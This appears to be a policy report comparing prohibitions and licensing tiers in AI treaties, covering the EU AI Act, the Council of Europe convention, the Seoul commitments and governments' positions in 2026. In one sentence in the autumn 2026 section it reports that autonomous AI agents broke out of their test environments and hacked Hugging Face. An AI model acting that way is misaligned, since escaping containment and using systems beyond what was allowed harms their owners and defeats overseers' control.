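Governments could put the prohibitions and the licensing rules in a single treaty. The Global Call's organisers seem to want this, since they say any treaty should contain a list of prohibitions, a way to verify them and an independent body to oversee both. In MIRI's draft agreement, the single text makes the supervised tier attractive, because a country can get AI chips only if it also accepts the bans. But governments negotiating a single treaty could demand narrower bans in return for accepting inspectors.

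Separate protocols under a framework treaty would protect the bans from some of that bargaining. One protocol could prohibit AI control of nuclear launches, another could ban self-replicating systems, and a third could set rules for licensing. Negotiators could finish the easy ones without waiting for the rest. MIRI expects different agreements to cover different parts of its draft in practice. This happened with nuclear weapons, where separate treaties created the inspection agency, limited the spread of the weapons and cut American and Soviet arsenals. But, as with mines, the most important countries could join the milder protocol and ignore the bans.

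The order of the protocols would then matter. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and stop AI development, and agree on a halt later. A government that doubts the danger might accept the Off Switch, since it commits nobody to stopping, but could then refuse the halt indefinitely. Many participants in Athens preferred to start smaller still, with government purchasing rules, sector-specific regulations and model laws that countries could adapt.

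The third option is to forbid everything above a threshold unless a regulator has licensed it. Article II of MIRI's draft contains a version of this, presuming that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove the developer's intent. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a default ban also covers dangers that nobody foresaw, because a new kind of system is illegal until licensed.

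However, a default ban on its own contains no red lines. A developer with good enough evidence could get a licence for anything, and a government keen to help its own companies might not demand much evidence. The Athens participants expected governments to claim national security exemptions, and under this system a government could license its own military projects. The treaty could prevent this by listing systems that no regulator may license, such as models that nobody can shut down. That combination looks stronger than a licensing rule alone or a list of prohibitions alone, which would soon be out of date. It also demands the most from governments, because they would have to build a licensing authority and accept limits on what it could approve.

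### Where the comparison with weapons holds

In frontier AI, as in the chemical industry, useful and dangerous work share the same equipment. Frontier AI also depends on objects that inspectors can count. According to MIRI's draft agreement, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML alone makes the machines that print them. Controls on those suppliers could work somewhat like controls on uranium. Jackson and colleagues also see a similarity in the reasoning, since the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and mines all treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them.

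Purpose determines whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon, but an owner's purpose doesn't settle which tier an AI model belongs in, because the same model can tutor a child, search for a vaccine and advise a poisoner. Inspectors also can't confirm that a country has eliminated a model by watching its destruction, as they did with nerve gas, because a single hidden copy would work as well as the original.

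Weapons also stay roughly as dangerous as they were when the treaty was signed, whereas new software can give an existing AI model abilities that regulators didn't consider when they licensed it. Governments would therefore have to revise the line between the tiers regularly, and each revision would give them another chance to weaken it.

Another difference is that no body of law comparable to humanitarian law forbids self-replicating software, so negotiators would find it harder to dilute that ban into a restatement of existing law, as they did with the prohibitions in Geneva. The exception is biological and chemical weapons, which existing conventions already ban. Several participants in Athens wanted to apply those conventions to AI through court rulings, partly because they feared a new treaty would be weaker.

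A mine ban does some good even if many countries stay out. But if MIRI is right that one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, a ban on building it could have 190 member countries and still fail because of one company in a country that hasn't joined.

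## What has become of prohibitions in tiered AI rules so far?

Governments have negotiated AI bans together with regulation in the European Union, in the Council of Europe and, more loosely, at a summit in Seoul. The EU adopted bans with exceptions, and in 2026 it added two more bans while postponing many of its other AI rules. The Council of Europe dropped a list of bans about six months after proposing it. In Seoul, governments left companies to decide which risks would make them stop.

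### Police facial recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits a few practices and regulates many more. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated matters. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal if their providers meet requirements on testing, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. General-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most other AI software is unrestricted or only has to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

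The longest dispute over Article 5 concerned live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people while they are still in front of the camera. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed banning police from using it in public places, but its proposal already included exceptions. Verdict, a technology news site, reported from a leaked draft that police could still use the technology in some circumstances, and that some members of the European Parliament wanted a complete ban.

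The Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023. National governments, whose police forces would have lost the technology, insisted on exceptions, and the Parliament's negotiators accepted them that December.

| Police purpose | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Allowed for victims of crime, including missing children | Banned | Allowed for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation |
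| Preventing attacks | Allowed if the threat is imminent | Banned | Allowed for imminent threats to life and for "foreseeable" terrorist attacks |
| Finding suspects | Allowed for 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Banned | Allowed for 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The final ban is much weaker than the Parliament's. It is looser on terrorism than the Commission's 2021 text but stricter on suspects. That text already required police to get approval from a court or an independent authority, except in emergencies. The final version also requires them to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

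The rest of Article 5 grew from four banned practices to eight during the negotiations. The additions include scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions. According to a news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, the Parliament's version also banned predictive policing, which uses data on past crime to forecast new offences. The final law bans this only when the prediction about a person is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

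The exceptions helped win governments' votes for the AI Act, which needed a qualified majority. Ambassadors from all 27 member states approved the compromise in February 2024. The exceptions could not increase the number of countries the Act covered, because an EU regulation applies in every member state, apart from opt-outs on policing that Denmark and Ireland have held for decades.

### Two new bans and a long delay

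The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) did so in July 2026. The stated reason was that late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, points out that lawmakers changed these duties before any company had to follow them.

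Parliament also used the amendment to extend the prohibited tier. Over the previous winter, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had used it to undress real women and children in photographs. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called a ban on such "nudification" apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Lawmakers added that ban and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an unofficial guide, describes this as the first expansion of Article 5 since the Act's adoption.

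The dates in the table come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, and from *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe.

| Part of the AI Act | What the 2026 amendments did |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Added two bans from 2 December 2026 and postponed none of the existing ones |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and policing | Postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
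| High-risk parts of regulated products, such as lifts | Postponed the duties to 2028 and narrowed the definition of a "safety component" |
| General-purpose models | Left the duties in force |
| Training of staff who use AI | Replaced a duty to ensure AI literacy with one to support it |

So the EU added prohibitions while it postponed duties in the regulated tier, but the new bans themselves contain a good deal of regulation. An app whose maker intends it to produce sexual images of children is illegal however carefully the maker runs it. Most image generators have other purposes, and their providers break the ban only if illegal images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. These might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Measures are adequate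 if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

A company can therefore keep a model that can produce these images if its safeguards are good enough. The regulation's preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. In practice, this makes much of the ban a safety standard, enforced with the heavier fines that the Act reserves for prohibited practices.

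The delay also weakens the conditions attached to the older ban on live facial recognition by police, although lawmakers left the ban's text unchanged. Live facial recognition is listed as a high-risk use, so police who rely on one of the ban's exceptions should use a system that meets the requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The ban and its exceptions have applied since February 2025, but those requirements will not apply until December 2027. Until then, police need a court's approval to use these systems, but providers do not have to certify them under the Act.

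### The duties for general-purpose models

The tier closest to frontier AI has survived so far, but it was nearly dropped before the Act was adopted. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a leading AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The final Act kept binding duties but let companies show compliance through a code of practice.

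Anton Leicht, a policy analyst whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks the AI Act has faltered because governments keep delaying it and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The 2026 amendments support his complaint about delay only for the high-risk tier. It is too early to judge enforcement, because the Commission's power to fine model providers began only in August 2026.

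Few governments have copied these duties. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. The EU's rules might still affect users elsewhere. One argument in the literature they review is that a company can write thorough documentation for Europe and offer other markets much less, because the model itself stays the same. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures change the model, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. If so, the regulated tier can cover people in countries that never agreed to it.

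### The bans that left the Strasbourg treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is the first binding international treaty on the subject and was open to non-European countries from the start. A preparatory committee had recommended that the treaty allow a full or partial moratorium or ban on some systems, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*.

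The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the chair of the negotiations proposed that June, went further. Article 14 listed three practices that "shall be banned":

- public authorities' use of AI with biometrics to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions
- social scoring that decides access to essential services and leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties
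- any other use by public authorities that is incompatible with democratic values, has no legitimate aim and is unnecessary in a democratic society

Article 13 would also have required governments to be able to ban other systems that posed an unacceptable risk, but only if nothing else could reduce the risk. Governments would have had to set up a procedure for lifting a ban once safeguards improved. A banned system could then have moved to a second tier under Article 12, which would have required preventive measures and record-keeping for systems with significant but acceptable risks.

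The ban on biometric identification had no exceptions. Read literally, it would have stopped police from using AI to scan crowds or to match a fingerprint from a murder scene.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collects the reactions governments sent that summer. Japan, an observer, listed every paragraph of Articles 13 and 14 among the provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and doubtful in practice. Malta agreed that governments should regulate social scoring, but thought a treaty on technology was the wrong place to do it, since the draft banned the use of AI in an activity and not the activity itself. Sweden asked why the chair had chosen these practices and who would settle the final list. Turkey wanted more detail on bans and risk levels. Microsoft asked for police to keep facial recognition under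 strict legal safeguards, including independent testing and a published policy on its use.

By January 2023, the list of prohibitions was gone. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept only a clause on possible bans, which the adopted treaty later weakened.

| Text | Bans | Other risky systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Three practices "shall be banned", and governments must be able to ban others | Providers and users must take "all necessary" preventive measures |
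| January 2023 | Governments must "provide for the possibility" of a ban where their own authorities think it necessary | Governments give guidance, and providers and users take "sufficient" measures |
| May 2024 | Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | Each party adopts or maintains measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks |

Article 16(4) of the adopted text requires a party to assess only those uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a party that considers none incompatible has nothing to assess. A party that does identify such a use can comply by examining it and deciding that a measure milder than a ban is enough.

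The rules for permitted systems also became weaker. Sweden had asked why the first draft required "all necessary" measures when "sufficient" ones might do, and the second draft changed the wording to "sufficient". The first draft also covered both public and private bodies, but under the final treaty each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies or to deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted this. As in Geneva, nobody seems to have received stronger regulation in exchange for weaker bans.

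It is harder to establish who removed the list. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a Euractiv news report that the United States had asked for civil society to be kept out of the drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's sources also thought the secretariat had given way because it wanted an American signature. That makes American influence plausible but does not show that Washington objected to the bans in particular. The EU had its own reason for caution. In August 2022 the Commission told member states to pause their engagement in the talks because it wanted to finish the AI Act first. A treaty with a stricter ban on biometrics would have interfered with that negotiation.

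### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 after its 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The convention opened for signature that September. The table uses the signatures listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

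| Group | Signed | Took part but has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, on behalf of its members | |
| Other Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Turkey |
| Countries outside the organisation | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

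Only the EU has ratified the convention, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. It therefore still binds nobody more than two years after its adoption.

Dropping the bans may have helped secure some signatures. Japan, which had doubted that the bans were feasible, signed in February 2025. The United States signed on the first day, which on paper was the most valuable gain because American companies lead frontier development. But it has not ratified the treaty, and if it did, it could choose how far to apply it to those companies. Six of the 11 outside countries have not signed even the weaker text. Only one of the five Latin American participants has signed, and Schwab and colleagues note that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations.

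The EU's ratification of the convention was a shallow commitment, in that it required little change. In a declaration recorded by the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it had already adopted.

### The thresholds promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to Jackson and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The summit produced no treaty. The ministers referred to "severe" risks, while the word "intolerable" comes from the companies' document. In it, each company promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

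This promise resembles a red line, except that each company sets its own. It attracted developers that a treaty might not have reached. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed, and so did the Chinese company Zhipu AI, although China did not sign the ministers' statement. The promise therefore covered a large share of frontier development from the start.

The companies have since published safety frameworks describing capabilities that would trigger extra security or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues find that these thresholds are largely qualitative. For example, a framework may refer to "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon without defining how much help is meaningful. Two companies acting in good faith could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

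Companies can also move their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which makes its limit depend on the least careful competitor. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Governments did not replace the companies' thresholds with shared ones. The ministers in Seoul had planned to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments agreed on none there. Later laws mostly require companies to have a threshold and write it down. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish the results. The companies' promise not to build a model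 that exceeds their thresholds is still voluntary.

No government at the Seoul summit asked for a red line to be removed, because nobody had proposed one. The summit may have let governments postpone deciding what they themselves would forbid, but without it several companies might have published nothing.

### When an exception helps

Some exceptions make a ban workable without helping people who want to abuse the technology. A company cannot find out whether its safeguards stop illegal images unless somebody tries to produce them, so the EU's new ban on sexual abuse material exempts compliance testing, as well as criminal investigations. Without its exemption for medical uses, the ban on intimate images could have covered software that simulates anatomy.

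The exceptions for police are more contentious because they permit the conduct the ban is aimed at. Defenders can argue that a camera might find a kidnapped child within the hour. Opponents correctly reply that a city has to install the cameras and software in advance. They argue that the only remaining protection is then a rule about when to switch them on. Whether that rule works will depend on how strictly courts examine requests and on whether national parliaments authorise the technology at all, which the Act leaves to them.

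The fate of the Strasbourg list suggests that a ban with no exceptions can fail. Its clause on biometrics was so broad that even governments worried about mass surveillance had reason to object, and the whole list was dropped. The EU's narrower ban is in force. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU could outvote a reluctant member, while the Council of Europe was trying to attract outsiders such as Japan and the United States. Still, a clause limited to live scanning of crowds, with an exception for kidnappings, would have been harder to dismiss as too ambitious.

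### Which tier was more fragile

During negotiations, prohibitions were more likely to be dropped than rules for permitted systems. Negotiators in Strasbourg removed all three bans before adoption but kept a reduced duty to manage risk, and those in Seoul never agreed on a common prohibition. In the EU, the Parliament supported a complete ban on live facial recognition for only six months.

Since adoption, the EU has not removed or postponed any ban, but it has delayed the regulated tier's high-risk duties by at least a year, before they had applied to anyone. Cost to companies probably explains much of this. Few European companies had planned to sell social scoring, so few had a reason to lobby against that ban, whereas the high-risk duties apply to thousands of ordinary products. The duties also require standards, trained inspectors and testing bodies, and a delay in any of these gives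 companies a fair argument for more time. A ban on a practice that many companies depended on would face the same pressure.

For frontier AI, the weakness during negotiation matters more at present because governments have not yet agreed on any red line to defend. The EU's new bans show that lawmakers can also start with a short list and extend it after a scandal, but the EU could do this by majority vote. Under both Strasbourg drafts, an amendment would have taken effect only after every party accepted it, so any one government could have indefinitely blocked a ban left out at the start.

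## Which governments would a licensing or safety tier bring in?

A licensing or safety tier would appeal most to governments of countries without frontier AI developers. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of 24 such countries signed statements on frontier AI safety. The tier would do much less to win over the United States, because the Trump administration objects to restrictive regulation and international oversight, and the tier would add more of both to a treaty.

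### What governments signed in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months later, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement that referred to AI systems gaining "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, according to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

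France then hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call of 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

| | September call | Paris Call |
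|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nine countries and nine companies |
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release, with "sufficient access" for evaluators | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Risk limits | States meet when a model crosses a capability threshold | No common limits |
| International body | Explore an institution that sets standards and enables verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |
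| Bans | None | None |

Almost all the provisions in both statements would fit in a regulated tier. The September call says that AI must remain under human control, but it does not identify any system that would be illegal, and crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting. In the Paris Call, developers promise to build ways to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. The Paris Call does not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

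These 24 governments have therefore accepted a loose version of the middle tier without any red lines. Adding a ban may be the harder step for them, though supporters of the two-tier approach hope that regulation will make bans acceptable. Their signatures don't show whether they would accept a ban.

The companies' participation may explain why the Paris wording on outside testing is weaker. A text that needed OpenAI's signature could hardly impose conditions OpenAI rejected, though the Paris Call was not a later draft of the September call, so this isn't dilution in the strict sense. The signatories also make a firmer commitment, to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires depends on the standards each country adopts. CeSIA, a French safety group that helps run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the Paris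 Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Neither statement is binding, so signing is weak evidence of support. Turkey signed the September call in the same month that it told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that their report created no new obligations. Not signing is also weak evidence of opposition. France, Japan and the UK did not sign in September but did in November, and some governments may not have been invited to Paris.

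### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

National rules are better evidence of what governments without frontier developers are willing to do. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: four in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru), three in Africa (South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria), two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates), five elsewhere in Asia (India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), and Australia. They chose jurisdictions that had not trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, but that mattered as markets or rule-makers. France was a borderline case because of Mistral, and Canada because of Cohere.

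The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in the original texts, and looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models, or verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and ways to detect breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

The paper records a "confirmed absence" when a full search found nothing in an area, which distinguishes a real gap from missing data. An outside expert reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The paper leaves out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules.

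Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had some in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and most provisions were not binding. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lacked the power to act on their findings, so a regulator could discover that a model helps people make nerve gas and have no authority to keep it off the market.

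The prohibitions mostly concern uses, so few resemble red lines on what a model can do. The researchers counted any provision on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because only advanced general-purpose models pose those risks. They also counted some older kinds of law that explicitly cover AI, such as rules on cloned voices and other synthetic media. So a government can have a prohibition in this dataset without having a position on self-replicating systems.

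Joining a licensing treaty would require new law in nearly all of these places, since only the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models. But the burden on their own industries would be small, because most companies needing licences would be American or Chinese. Schwab and colleagues say these governments must govern models made by companies they can neither license nor tax. A treaty could give them some influence over those companies.

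Eleven of the twenty signed at least one of the autumn statements, counting the Commission's signature as the EU's. The other nine are Brazil, Chile, India, Israel, Nigeria, Peru, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. Some look like plausible recruits. Nigeria, like Kenya, is drafting some of the sample's strictest duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Taiwan's absence probably reflects its diplomatic status more than its views on AI.

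### Four different objections

A government might refuse an AI treaty because it dislikes bans, licensing, binding commitments or a role for the United Nations. A regulated tier can address only the objection to bans, by reassuring the government that most systems will stay legal. The table summarises the main governments' positions in December 2026.

| | Bans | Licensing or required testing | Binding agreement | UN oversight |
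|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open to some limits on military use | Opposes restrictive regulation | Rejects new global governance | Rejects it |
| China | Says humans must always control AI | Requires security assessments at home | No clear commitment | Wants the UN as the main channel |
| European Union | Has ten in its AI Act | Requires testing of the largest models | Has ratified the Strasbourg convention | Commission supports exploring a new institution |
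| United Kingdom | Wants a rule that humans stay in control | Wants independent checks | Proposes a G20 compact | Working mainly through the G20 |
| India | No clear position on frontier AI | Prefers to rely on existing law for now | No clear position | No clear position |
| Russia | No clear position on frontier AI | Wants each state to set its own controls | Wants dialogue by consensus | Accepts talks only between governments |

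#### The United States

In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reported that in September President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A year earlier, the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* had already quoted Kratsios as saying that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control.

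A middle tier would not remove these objections, and a tier with an international licensing body would make them stronger. Congress is less hostile to regulation, since Senate negotiators have considered a federal power to block unsafe models. But a senator who wants an American agency to judge American models may still refuse to let an international body do it.

#### China

China's objections concern who would control the system. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony". In April a Chinese envoy in Vienna backed the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

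China might therefore accept a regulated tier under the UN and reject the same rules from a group of American allies. It already requires security assessments of many public AI services, so official approval would not be new to its companies. Open models would be harder to agree on, because Fu urged countries to promote them and a strict licensing system might forbid companies to publish the weights of powerful models. Chinese support for "oversight" is also far from consent to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

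#### Britain and the European Union

Britain wants an agreement that both of these governments could join. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked countries to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, would provide for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Stanciuc says Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

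The Compact resembles the regulated tier, although the phrase "line in the sand" suggests a prohibition. A rule requiring that people be able to intervene would allow any system whose owner meets that condition. The Compact could still become a red line if its final text outlawed models that nobody can shut down.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Russia and the EU, so a compact that all its members accepted would cover nearly all frontier development. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could block the compact. Incident reporting seems the easiest of the three elements to agree on, since Washington and Beijing have already made a narrow deal about it. Independent checks would be harder, because someone outside the company, and perhaps outside the country, would need access to the model.

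The EU has the fewest objections because its law already contains both red lines and a regulated tier. Its caution during the Strasbourg negotiations suggests it might still resist treaty terms stricter than the AI Act. A regulated tier isn't needed to win over the EU, but it could make a treaty easier for the EU to join by matching duties that European companies already have.

#### India and Russia

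India's position is an important gap in the evidence. In November 2025 its technology ministry published guidelines concluding that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. That suggests reluctance about licensing, but India could decline to regulate at home and still want the countries with frontier developers to regulate theirs. Its size makes it valuable as a member and as a market, but other developing countries' signatures on an agreement would not show that India supports it.

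Russia told the Security Council that human control of AI matters but that each state should decide on the controls, according to Shang and Tan (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia took the same position on autonomous weapons. An international licensing standard would directly conflict with that position. Russia might accept a treaty that left all licensing to national governments, because it would require very little.

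### Could licensing drive governments away?

Some governments might accept a short list of bans but refuse a treaty that also included a licensing system. The best evidence is that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required no regulator and no inspections of either country's laboratories.

Trump and Xi have since discussed AI more broadly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), writes that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should be "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the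 leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

Washington seems willing to discuss some limits with Beijing while rejecting global governance. If negotiators insisted on adding a licensing authority, they might lose a ban that both countries would otherwise accept. But the limits discussed so far would require little of either country. Neither government is known to want a machine that launches nuclear missiles on its own, so promising not to build one is what treaty scholars call a shallow commitment.

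Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar division to the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he suggested "narrow agreements that all countries can support", such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He separately proposed common testing standards and systems for evaluating models and verifying commitments. A treaty containing only the ban could attract almost every government, partly because the 1972 convention already outlaws biological weapons however they are designed. A new red line would add much more if it restricted models that can help untrained people make such weapons, but enforcing that would require the tests Amodei listed separately.

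Licensing could also repel governments because it may look like a disguised pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a treaty adopted Altman's standard and regulators accepted the institute's judgement, they might have to refuse every application for a much stronger model. A government that accepted licensing to avoid a ban would then face something close to one. Regulators could avoid this by asking for less evidence, but this would weaken the safety tier.

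Smaller developers have another reason for concern, because a start-up may not survive a year of testing, while a company with thousands of employees can spread the cost of a licence over many customers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Council about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI to spread those capabilities, and stronger standards for disclosing incidents. Hugging Face would benefit from more open models, but governments outside the United States and China have their own reasons to share his concern. If leading developers get their models licensed first and then help write the tests, latecomers may never catch up.

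The Paris Call seems to try to meet this objection. It treats removing safeguards from models as a danger, but also calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight development. France, Canada and Japan, which all have their own AI companies, signed it. Their signatures suggest that safety obligations do not automatically deter governments with smaller AI industries. A compulsory licence would be a harder test, because companies can ignore a promise about testing "where appropriate" much more easily than a regulator's refusal.

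Even governments with no AI industry might fear American retaliation if they licensed AI systems. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A law that kept an unlicensed OpenAI model out of a country might provoke a similar threat, but a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would be unlikely to.

On present evidence, licensing could narrow support in Washington and perhaps Moscow, while milder safety obligations widen it elsewhere. The two autumn statements contain plenty of regulation and no bans, which is evidence against a general aversion to regulation. But neither statement proposes licensing, so they are poor evidence about it. The most prominent advocate of licensing at the Security Council was a scientist, Yoshua Bengio, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab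 chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

### What states without developers want

Many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about restricting it. Schwab and colleagues note that much domestic policy in their sample concerns access to computing power, skills and support for local languages. A treaty that offered these governments only prohibitions would not address what they spend most of their effort on.

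The September call warns against widening the gap between countries and asks governments to ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Kenya and South Africa both signed it. Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties that offered assistance had more members, though that result may overstate what assistance can do.

However, Washington and Beijing already offer help with AI outside any treaty. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of its technology. China leads a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building. In May 2026, Fu described the group to its members as a response to the need for AI governance to keep pace with the technology (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). More than 120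 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended one of the group's events, according to Fudan University. A country that can get training from China and chips from the United States has less reason to accept treaty obligations in return for similar help. Open models weaken the incentive further, because anyone can download them.

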